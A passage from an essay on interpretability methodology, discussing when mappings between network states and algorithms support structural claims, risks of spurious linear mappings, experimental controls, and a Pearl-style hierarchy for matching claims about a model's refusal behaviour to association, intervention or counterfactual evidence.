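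Usually, though, we want an explanation to predict new cases. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If she is using the general algorithm, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. To support such predictions, the algorithm has to match states that are "native to how the system works", so that new inputs lead to the right states without a new mapping. Geiger and colleagues mention that Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear mappings to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task.

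This is a good answer, and the failure on new names is the kind of evidence it requires. But it makes the constraint depend on what we want to explain, which seems too lenient for structural representation. The second network in our example has no state for *R* that anything uses, whether or not we give it a new task. For a structural claim, we should also require that the network's own later layers respond to the relations in question.

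Restricting the search to linear mappings helps with that network. If we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, *R* is the product of its two units, which a linear formula can't compute. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings also connect unrelated features in ways that imitate the variable we're looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations would lower this risk, but rotations can miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues therefore advise choosing the restriction case by case, based on how we have reason to think the network encodes the information.

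An experimenter can still guard against false matches by fixing the permitted mappings before the test, running the same search on an untrained network, and testing the result on inputs not used in the search. She should also test where in the network each variable is, because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show this (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

### Matching the claim to the evidence

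In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Shruti Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish three kinds of claim. Their example is a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
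| Intervention: changing the activations changes the refusal rate | Activations there affect refusal in the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual: a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it answered | The change would have caused refusal on that request | Whether it would do the same on other requests |

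The third kind is easier to obtain for a network than for a patient, since an experimenter can rerun the same input with a single change. Deciding what to hold fixed is still difficult. If later components compensate for a missing circle, whether the network would have failed without it depends on whether we let them compensate.

Joshi and colleagues separate sufficiency from necessity. Patching one set of activations may be sufficient to change an answer but not necessary, because patching another set could have the same effect. They support both restoring activations in a damaged run to see whether the right answer returns and damaging them in a normal run to see whether it disappears. They also warn that successful steering doesn't prove that a model represents the concept. The steering direction may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.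 The evidence would be stronger if the same direction worked on different kinds of input and interventions on it combined with the model's other computations as expected.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could interpret roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The study doesn't show that half the findings are wrong. The researchers had to judge how strong a claim each verb usually implies, and they acknowledge that some of these verbs may be conventional in the field.
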